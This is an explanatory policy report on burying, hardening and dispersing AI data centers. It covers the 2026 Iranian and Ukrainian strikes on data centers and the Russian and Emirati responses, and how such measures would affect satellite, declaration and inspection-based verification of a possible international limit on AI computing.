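# Underground, Hardened and Dispersed AI Data Centers under International Agreements

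## AI data centers, limits on them, and how compliance is checked

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings housing enough specialized chips to train or run advanced AI models. The largest now use as much electricity as a city, and most of them are long halls ringed with cooling fans that anyone with a good satellite photograph can find. States that fear sabotage or missile strikes have reasons to bury such sites, strengthen them or scatter their chips over many places. Under an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits AI development or the computing power used for it, other states would have a reason to oppose such measures, because they could trust the limit only if they could find and count the chips.

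Negotiators have faced a similar conflict over missile silos and underground uranium plants. Data centers differ from both, starting with how companies build them.

### What the buildings contain

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it as it processes vast amounts of text, images or other data. Inference means using the finished model. Both run on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. One common Nvidia server holds 72 GPUs, and a large site has thousands of such servers. Because a new chip can do the work of several old ones, analysts measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs (an older standard chip) that would match its peak speed.

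The table below lists the five largest known data centers by power in late November 2026. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), is a large Chinese site for comparison. The figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization, based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Site | Owner or operator | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
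| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

A data center's power capacity in megawatts is a poor guide to its computing capacity, although it is a fair guide to the size of the site. New Carlisle, for example, has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity.

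H100-equivalents measure computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), drawing partly on the company's stock-market filing, lists clusters that total at least 440,000 Nvidia chips by June 2026. The site was then rated at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, so each chip counted as about two and a half H100s. At that ratio, the November figure implies a little under 600,000 chips at the site.

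For scale, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Data centers usually get their power from the grid through a substation and keep rows of diesel generators for backup. Some owners do not wait for the grid. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi and added banks of batteries next to the building.

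Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is too bulky to fit indoors, so it sits on the roof or along the outside walls. The first phase of Colossus 2, about 200 MW, had 121 air-cooled chillers, and the company later added fields of large fans. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers use.

Chips training the same model must constantly exchange updates to it, which requires very fast network links. Much slower links are enough for answering a user's text request. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are within roughly 10 km of each other, whether or not a cable connects them.

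The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing costs about $38 billion, with about $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utilities. An owner worried about missiles would therefore mainly want to protect the equipment inside the building. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site doubles every ten months for power and every seven months for computing capacity. Colossus 2, which grew up around an existing building, went from land clearing to a first cluster of about 110,000 chips in under eight months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

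### Why an agreement would limit computing power

Chips are easier to regulate than trained models, which are files that a thief can copy, or the know-how behind those models, which is in people's heads. Chips are physical objects, they come from a narrow supply chain, and AI development requires them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives these reasons for tracking chips, and adds that the size of a training run is sometimes used as a proxy for how dangerous the resulting model may be.

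Limits on computing power can also leave most people unaffected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) confine their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers the leading developers and their mass-market services but not a university laboratory. They explain that verification matters because a state that restrains itself while a rival secretly does not may end up worse off than with no agreement.

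Computing power is attractive as a basis for treaty limits because it can be counted, but it is an imperfect proxy. As programmers find more efficient methods, the same chips can train a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Baker and colleagues concede that a state could verify a limit on training perfectly and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger.

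No AI agreement of this kind is in force in December 2026, and none is publicly under negotiation. The United States and China have come closest. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agenda was to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert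 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The announced agenda does not include limits on chips or data centers.

The only binding AI treaty adopted so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is not yet in force, and it concerns the consistency of AI use with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania joined in June. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months after that. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification in late October, from the European Union, so the treaty could not enter into force before February 2027. No AI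 treaty has yet been applied to a buried data center, so how one would treat such a site has to be argued from proposals and older treaties.

### What a verifier has to find out

If several states agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would need to know where the others' chips are, how many there are and what they are doing. In a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a verifier compares the chip-hours available at a site with those its operator can account for. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a thirty-day month. If the operator has convincing records for 70 million, the remaining 2 million equal about 2,800 chips working all month, and the verifier must decide whether that is enough for a violation. To test the records, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. But the calculation is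 reliable only if the verifier knows about all the state's chips, and it would miss an unreported hall of 20,000 chips at the same site or a second site elsewhere. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must therefore confirm that the declared uses are what the operator claims and also rule out undeclared uses, whether at known data centers, in hidden ones or in large scattered collections of chips.

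National technical means are one of the three basic ways of checking compliance in arms control. They are the satellites and other remote sensors that one state uses to monitor another. The term comes from the SALT agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the 1970s to limit nuclear missiles. The agreements also banned "deliberate concealment", meaning measures taken on purpose to impede this monitoring. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

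Much the same holds for data centers, and Epoch AI's work gives an idea of what even a private group can do with commercial pictures. Its analysts look for three features in combination: cooling units, backup generators in a row, and a substation. They then estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans and work inward:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

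Dividing the result by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. The pictures can also show whether a hall is running. In March 2026 the analysts judged one building at Horinger not yet fully operational because there was no water vapor over its cooling towers and a crane was still above it. By May they counted it as operational because the moving fans had left colored smears in the image and cars were parked out front.

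The estimates are rough, though. Epoch AI reckons that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site the size of Colossus 2, seen only from above, that would mean a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW, a margin of well over 100,000 chips in either direction. Observers often cannot see who uses the chips or for what. The catalogue is also incomplete, covering 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. This is partly because Epoch AI favors large sites that opened in 2024 or later, but smaller sites are also harder to find.

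Declarations help states check compliance. A state declares a site by reporting its location and purpose to its treaty partners or to an inspectorate. Other states can then compare the declared sites with their own images, and any large site missing from the list is suspect regardless of what happens inside.

The third method is on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This access would also let inspectors restrict what the chips do, without reading any code. They could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and slow the connections between groups. Each group could still answer text requests, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

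Neither proposal relies heavily on satellites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, and Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to six other layers of verification, which range from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. If they are right, hiding a data center from satellites weakens verification less than one might expect, provided that inspectors can go inside. However, much of the chip-based technology still needs years of development, and inspectors can't visit a site until they know where it is. Remote sensors and ordinary intelligence work remain the main ways to find undeclared sites.

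### Protecting a site and hiding it

Burial means placing a data center underground, in a mine, tunnel or excavated hall. Hardening means strengthening a site so that it keeps working, or its owner can repair it, after an attack of a given size. Dispersal means spreading computing power over many sites so that no single attack destroys much of it. Owners use these measures to increase survivability, the share of a capability expected to remain after an attack. Some strategists want rivals' survivability to stay low because, under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Camouflage means making a site hard to see or identify, and it protects the site only while the attacker stays fooled.

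Protecting a facility and hiding it are separate measures, although building inside a mountain does both. Thick concrete shielded the missile in a Cold War silo, but the other side could see the silo in satellite photographs and count it. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts have much less to identify it by in satellite images. However, it is an ordinary commercial building with little protection against a missile.

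Burying a data center hides its halls, but the heat still has to be released somewhere. Dispersal increases the number of sites a verifier has to know about, even if none of them is concealed. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, in which case inspectors would have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Hardening can be the most innocent of the four measures and still interfere with verification. A concrete roof over the chillers of a declared site may protect them from a drone, but it also hides the fans that other states use to estimate the site's power and, from that, its number of chips. If an agreement caps the number of chips and relies on satellites alone, the roof hides evidence of what the parties agreed to limit. If inspectors can go inside to count the chips, the roof hides only the fans, which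 the agreement does not limit. The roof is the same in both cases, so the thickness of its concrete cannot settle whether the owner has broken the rules. That depends on which facts a protective measure hides and whether the agreement limits those facts.

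## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and how governments responded

Data centers became targets in two wars in 2026. Iran hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Ukraine hit at least six sites in Russia in October. Russian and Emirati officials have since discussed moving some data centers underground, but they have done little beyond planning so far.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's cloud

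The war in the Gulf began in February with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. AWS confirmed damage to the buildings and interruptions to their power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), and water from the fire suppression systems then caused further damage.

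More than six months later, AWS was still making repairs and gave no date for finishing them. In September it told customers to move to its sites in other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. By then, cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the three sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

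Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for giving the Gulf's civilian data centers a military use as well. A CNN analysis, republished as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), puts more weight on economics. In its account, Iran responds to military force by inflicting economic pain, and has fired at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions for the same purpose.

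Both motives may have played a part, but they have different implications for an owner deciding how to protect a site. Moving military work elsewhere might make the building safer if Iran attacked because of that work, but not if Iran wanted to cause economic damage, since any expensive data center would serve that purpose.

The three Amazon sites provided ordinary cloud computing, renting storage and servers to businesses. Brookings treats the attacks on them as a warning about the much larger AI data centers planned for the region. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming one of these, Stargate UAE, as a potential target. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Stargate UAE is the first part of a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

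Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. The Straits Times published the Reuters report as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The location had not been public, but Iran evidently knew it. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

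### Ukrainian drones against Yandex

Ukraine began striking Russian data centers in October in response to Russian strikes on data centers in Kyiv, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The main target was Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, which runs a search engine and a cloud business. Within a week, drones hit three of its six data centers. The table draws on *Цели обработки данных* (2026), a report by the Russian business daily Kommersant.

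| Yandex site | Date of attack | Power capacity | Reported effect | Supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | Night of 7–8 October | About 12 MW | Completely out of action | Two |
| Kaluga | 9 October | 63 MW | Partly out of action | None |
| Vladimir region | Night of 10–11 October | About 40 MW | Stopped | One |

Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode. Across Russia, people had trouble sending email, making payments and using phone navigation, and some diabetes patients lost access to the apps that monitor their blood sugar. Market sources told Kommersant that replacing the equipment would take up to six months.

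Kommersant puts the lost capacity at about 115 MW, in a market already 150 to 200 MW short of demand. The 115 MW is the full capacity of all three sites, which overstates the immediate loss because Kaluga was still partly working.

Unlike Amazon's sites, two of the Yandex sites did AI work as well as cloud computing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These were presumably Sasovo and Vladimir, which housed the company's three supercomputers. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, which are a generation older than the H100. Russia will struggle to replace these chips because they are American-designed.

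The October strikes are therefore the clearest case so far of a military attack taking AI computing out of service. However, the three sites were small, together having less than a tenth of the power capacity of Colossus 2. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race and cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

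Drones then attacked a Sberbank data center in the Saratov region on 14 October and one belonging to the internet company VK in the Leningrad region on 18 October. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said its services were running normally, but this is weak evidence of resilience because the data center was still under construction. By 26 October, drones had also attacked Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

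### Russia's recommendations and the Rostelecom talks

On 21 October the Russian digital ministry announced a task force to protect communications networks, above all from drones. Four days later Kommersant reported that the ministry had approved recommendations for data centers. They cover existing sites as well as planned ones, whoever owns them, and sort critical data centers by how much harm an attack would do:

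- K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. The ministry prefers to have these underground, in rock or in bunkers.
- K2 covers sites that serve important regional or industrial systems, where a disruption could last four hours or more. Solid buildings above ground are acceptable.
- K3 covers corporate data centers whose loss would hurt particular organizations but not the state. These may stay in ordinary buildings.

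The grade depends on how quickly losing the data center would affect the state, not on how many chips it contains. A private cluster that trains AI models would probably be graded K3, because stopping a training run doesn't interrupt any government service. Unless the ministry changes the criteria, it will most want the data centers that run government systems to be underground, and these need not contain many AI chips.

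For existing sites, the ministry recommends making them less visible from the air and adding barriers, anti-drone nets, sensors and electronic jamming. Server halls, cooling and power supplies should withstand shrapnel and blast waves. The ministry also advises companies to spread their data and computing over distant locations, so that damage to one building does not stop the system. When choosing new sites, companies should consider the distance to the national border, airfields, power plants and major roads.

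Antipov (2026) notes in *Серверы уходят в бункеры. Российский интернет готовится к новой реальности* that the ministry has not said publicly which provisions will be binding or when they would take effect. Market participants expect hosting and cloud prices to rise by about 10 percent. Some experts estimate that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost.

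The most concrete Russian plan for a new underground site came from Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider. In mid-October one of its senior executives, Valery Ermakov, spoke of a need for "doomsday" backup data centers. On 2 November the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the company was working on underground sites. According to Kommersant's *«Ведомости» узнали о работе «Ростелекома» и «Норникеля» над подземными ЦОДами* (2026), a Rostelecom manager described the work, and a person close to the talks said the company was discussing a site with the mining company Nornickel.

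The manager described three levels of protection: a customer can keep copies of its data at a backup site, spread its services over several distant sites, or pay for a buried data center built for the most serious threats.

A consultant cited in ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) says that building underground would raise construction costs by 30 to 40 percent because of mining work, waterproofing and ventilation. The total cost of an AI data center would rise by a smaller percentage, since most of the money goes into the servers. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, adding 40 percent to the cost of the building, land and utilities would raise the total by about 13 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the consultant's figure is for Russian sites of unspecified size, but it suggests that cost alone would not stop a rich state from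 burying an AI data center.

Rostelecom has since backed away from Russia's best-known plan for an underground data center. On 1 December, its chief executive called building such centers a difficult task, and the company was not building any, according to Vedomosti's *Глава «Ростелекома» назвал сложной задачей строительство подземных ЦОДов* (2026). The talks with Nornickel may have been exploratory, or the company may have dropped the idea.

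Russia has at least one working data center in a bunker, but it predates the attacks. The cloud provider RuVDS runs it in Korolyov, outside Moscow, in a shelter that the armed forces gave up in the early 1990s.

### The redesign of the UAE's AI campus

The September accounts of underground data centers in the Gulf originated with the Reuters report of 11 September. A Wall Street Journal article followed within days. Reuters spoke to six anonymous people familiar with the plans for the Abu Dhabi campus, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

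The campus was to have 5 GW of capacity, about four times as much as Colossus 2, on a single 26-square-kilometer site. Four of the sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering putting some of them underground.

Two sources added that the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

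Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, neither confirmed nor ruled out the redesign. It told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review".

Only the first phase, Stargate UAE, is under construction. It is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, and its first 200 MW were due to open in 2026. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans expected this phase to continue at its current site, with some protection against air attack. The remaining 4 GW are only planned, and some customers have not committed. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease by mid-September, according to Tom's Hardware.

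Reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defenses may not keep the UAE's data centers safe. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

### Protected sites and hidden ones

Few of the measures that Russia and the UAE have discussed since the attacks have moved beyond the planning stage. The table shows each measure's status in the latest reports and its likely effect on another state's ability to find and count chips.

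| Measure | Status | Effect on outside observers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-drone nets in Russia | Operators are installing them | May obscure equipment beneath them |
| Lower visibility from the air in Russia | Recommended by the ministry | Hides the site |
| Bunkers for strategic sites in Russia | Recommended by the ministry | Hides the halls |
| Buried Rostelecom data center | Discussed; not under construction | Would hide the halls |
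| Spreading the UAE campus over several sites | Likely, according to Reuters' sources | More sites to find |
| Underground or mountain sites in the UAE | Under consideration | Would hide the halls |
| Air defenses and stronger concrete in the UAE | Part of the redesign, according to Reuters' sources | Little or none |

The Russian ministry's advice to make sites less visible from the air is the only one of these measures intended solely for concealment. It is meant to make targets harder for drones to find, but camouflage that misleads a Ukrainian drone planner might also mislead a treaty partner's analyst counting cooling fans in satellite images.

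Dispersal in the UAE would probably do less harm to verification. If the remaining 4 GW were split equally among ten sites, each would have 400 MW, more than twice the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, which Epoch AI already tracks by satellite. The sites would be hard to find only if the capacity were split among far more of them, or if they were also buried.

The timing of these measures suggests that they were responses to the wars. Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran first fired on the Gulf states, and the Russian ministry completed its recommendations less than three weeks after the strike on Sasovo. None of the measures began as a way to evade an AI agreement, since no such agreement exists. But according to ServerNews, an underground data center has a working life of 15 to 20 years. If Russia or the UAE builds one now for protection against drones, it could outlast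 that threat and still be in use when governments negotiate limits on AI. By then it might hold different chips.

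## What burial, hardening and dispersal each protect

Russian and Emirati officials have discussed bunkers, concrete and extra sites as defenses against the same drones, but these measures protect different things. Burial protects the chips, while hardening mainly protects the power and cooling equipment around them. Dispersal protects most of an owner's computing power by spreading it across sites, accepting that an attacker will destroy some of it.

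An owner can keep a finished AI model safe from missiles without burying, hardening or dispersing data centers, because the model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, and keeping a copy in another city costs very little. Protecting the ability to train and run models is much more expensive.

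| Attack | Burial | Hardening | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Chips safe, outside equipment exposed | Good protection for outside equipment | Attacker must hit many sites |
| Cruise missiles | Chips mostly safe, outside equipment exposed | Limits the damage | Attacker must hit many sites |
| Penetrating bombs | Depends on depth and rock | Little protection | Attacker needs bombs for every site |
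| Ground sabotage | Fewer entrances to guard | Slows intruders | More sites to guard |
| Cyberattack | No protection | No protection | Little protection if sites share software |

### Mines and bunkers in use

Most underground data centers occupy space originally dug for another purpose, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). Pionen, 30 meters below Stockholm, began as a civil defense shelter in 1943. The American company Iron Mountain rents out about 31,000 square meters of data center space in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania, according to Semafor.

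The Lefdal Mine Datacenter on Norway's west coast is a better guide to what AI would need. It houses supercomputers in a former olivine mine and so far uses one of the mine's six levels. It had 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction in March 2026, when 3i Infrastructure agreed to buy a majority stake. DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* puts its eventual capacity at up to 200 MW, in 75 halls with 120,000 square meters of floor space.

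Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a 42 MW surface site with about 51,000 H100-equivalents, which cost $1.6 billion. Lefdal is therefore about as large as a modest AI data center. Colossus 2 has 34 times as much power in use as Lefdal, and even at full capacity Lefdal would have less than a sixth of Colossus 2's power. The gap is likely to widen, since Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, enough to fill 20 to 80 mines of Lefdal's planned size. Lefdal's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, said in Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that power supply limits the site more than space in the mountain does.

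New bunkers are smaller still. Survival Condo, a Kansas company, offers space 60 meters underground behind concrete walls 2.7 meters thick. The cheapest data center it has priced came to $45 million, including living quarters. It had four floors for computers, with only one in use at the start. None of the builders who spoke to Semafor cited a completed project. A physicist told the outlet that a missile landing within about 300 meters would still damage such a bunker.

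Rock stops drones and most cruise missiles before they reach the chips. Penetrating bombs have heavy steel cases and explode only after burrowing into the ground, so they threaten shallow halls. A hall's protection from these bombs depends on how much rock lies overhead and how hard it is. Lefdal's halls lie some 700 meters inside the mountain, but that distance does not show how well they are protected from above.

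### A 150 MW site in a mine

A state that wanted 150 MW of computing in a mine like Lefdal would need 90,000 square meters, or about 56 halls, at Lefdal's ratio of floor space to power. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a surface site in Utah with 133 MW, 151,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $5.0 billion. At the same ratios of chips and cost to power, the mine would hold about 170,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $5.6 billion before any extra expense for burial.

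The chips are not the only load. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives Lefdal's ratio of total power to computing power as 1.15, which is low because cold seawater does much of the cooling:

150 MW × 1.15 = 172.5 MW

Lefdal draws power from a 132-kilovolt line and steps the voltage down with 30 MW transformers. The example needs six of them. The operator put Lefdal's transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep out people and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. It also drilled separate routes for the cables. A state can therefore bury much of a substation, but the power lines still have to cross open country.

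If an attacker cut every power line, the site would depend on its generators. Diesel engines burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 172.5 MW would take about 43,000 liters of fuel an hour, more than a typical tanker truck carries. The engines also need shafts for air and exhaust. Survival Condo says its bunkers could run for years on their own power, but they use far less of it.

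The operator also has to get about 172.5 MW of heat out of the mountain. At Lefdal, fjord water at 8°C passes through heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, according to BeBeez, so the example would need 23. If the seawater warms by 10°C, the flow is:

172,500 kW ÷ (4 kJ per kg per °C × 10°C) ≈ 4,300 kg per second

The cooling system uses enough water to fill an Olympic swimming pool every ten minutes. Its intake and outlet have to reach the fjord, where an attacker could damage them. A mine far from cold water would need fans or cooling towers on the surface instead.

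If the seawater cooling stopped, the heat would stay in the mine. In halls 10 meters high, the chips' 150 MW of heat would warm the air by about 8°C a minute if nothing else absorbed it. The equipment and the water in the pipes would slow the rise, but the operator would still have to shut down the chips long before anyone could repair a broken intake.

Burial therefore turns a strike that might destroy the chips into one that causes an outage. This matters because servers and networking account for about $3.8 billion of the $5.6 billion. Burial doesn't guarantee that a training run will continue during a war. The length of the outage depends mainly on spare parts and how often the attacker strikes again.

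Estimates differ on whether burying a data center raises or lowers its cost. The Russian consultant's figure of 30 to 40 percent extra for construction would add roughly $530 to $710 million to the $1.8 billion that the building, land and utilities would cost on the surface. Andersson told Capacity that using a mine lets Lefdal spend only 40 to 50 percent of what an above-ground data center costs. He was promoting his own site, and his comparison seems to cover the halls rather than the servers. The two claims are compatible because the consultant included mining work, while Lefdal started with existing caverns. A state with a suitable mine near cold water and a strong power line might save money by burying a data center, but few states will have many such places.

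### Hardening the equipment outside

Hardening protects a site only against attacks up to a particular size. A long-range drone typically carries tens of kilograms of explosive, while a cruise missile carries several hundred. A net that makes a drone explode a few meters short of a transformer, with a wall behind the net to stop fragments, may protect the transformer from the drone but not from the missile.

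Cooling equipment is especially difficult to protect because it needs open air. Removing 150 MW of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 12,000 cubic meters of air per second. At 5 meters per second, that flow needs openings totaling 2,500 square meters, about a third of a soccer field. The owner can cover the fans with nets, steel grilles or a raised roof, but cannot seal them behind concrete.

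Transformers and generators need less air, so walls can surround them more closely. Separating them also keeps one explosion from disabling the whole row. American buyers wait more than two years for a large transformer, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, and the institute recommends a national reserve of key grid components. An owner with a spare transformer in a protected hall could restore power as soon as it was installed. Inside the building, separate compartments would limit the spread of fire and of sprinkler water, which added to the damage at Amazon's Gulf sites.

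Some Russian data centers were already strengthening the defenses around their outside equipment before the October strikes, according to the head of the hosting company RuVDS, cited by Antoniuk (2026) in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Operators also had a legal reason to act, because a decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in late August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it.

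Hardening is probably the cheapest measure for an existing site. Russian experts expect such measures to add 5 to 10 percent to costs, which would be $90 to $180 million for the 150 MW example if the percentage applies to the building and utilities but not the chips. Hardening at this level protects against a few drones or a near miss by a larger weapon, but it would not save a surface hall from a direct hit by a penetrating bomb.

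Semafor notes that bunkers do not protect against cyberattacks. A hacker who gains control of the pumps or power switches can shut down a site without damaging its walls. Concrete also does not stop a dishonest employee who is allowed through the guarded entrance.

### What work distant sites can share

Answering users' requests is the easiest work to disperse because each site runs its own copy of the model. If one site is lost, its requests can go to the others.

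Much of reinforcement learning also works well across dispersed sites. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that score best. Distant sites can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back the results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a run that used more than 800 groups of computers. Generating attempts in that run took four times as much computing as updating the model.

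Pretraining, the long first stage of training, is harder to split. The simplest approach is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model, works through a different share of the data, and averages its adjustments with those of the other sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which a batch of data takes 4 seconds to process and 1 second to synchronize, so the chips lose 20 percent of their time. The loss would be far greater over ordinary long-distance links.

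One remedy is to build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Synchronizing the sites would take about 220 milliseconds after each batch of roughly 5 seconds, adding at most 5 percent to the training time. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. These figures are calculations, but Nvidia tested a similar method in May 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

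Another remedy is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google in which the sites also don't wait for one another. It divides the model into 24 fragments, and each site shares one fragment per step. A central program merges whatever has arrived, leaving out any site that has failed, and sends the result back.

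*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In other tests, training continued after the researchers removed whole groups of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system split into eight independent groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop failed chips.

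Unlike these random failures, a military attack could target the central program, so the owner would need standby copies of it elsewhere. Nvidia's demonstration used a large model but only two sites, and Google's used several regions but a small model. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for training models above 100 billion parameters over slow links, and *GeoPipe* (2025) reports a test network of 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. Together, this work makes a large training run across 20 sites plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

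### Splitting 200 MW over 20 sites

Twenty sites of 10 MW would each hold about 11,000 H100-equivalents. Each would be slightly smaller than the Yandex site at Sasovo that Ukraine disabled in one night, so it is reasonable to assume that one successful hit disables one site. After five hits:

surviving share = (20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 75 percent

Suppose 200 MW of computing is spread evenly across 20 sites, and an attacker destroys five of them. The owner keeps 150 MW, and the rest of a training run takes a third longer. The attacker would need to hit 15 sites to cut the network to a quarter of its power. If the same 200 MW stood in four buildings on one campus, four hits could stop all of it.

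This assumes the sites fail independently. If each substation served two sites, five hits on substations would disconnect ten sites and leave only half the power. Dispersal also spreads guards and air defenses more thinly, which could make each hit easier.

The network burden depends on how often the sites synchronize. When they pass updates around a ring, each site sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the model, where N is the number of sites. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits is 16 terabits, so with 20 sites:

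2 × 19/20 × 16 terabits = 30.4 terabits per site

If the sites synchronize every 5 seconds and pause for no more than a quarter of a second, each needs to send about 120 terabits per second. If they instead spread one full exchange over 24 steps, as Google's method does, each needs only about 250 gigabits per second. Adding sites hardly changes these figures, since the factor in the formula rises from 1.75 for eight sites to 1.9 for 20 and never reaches 2.

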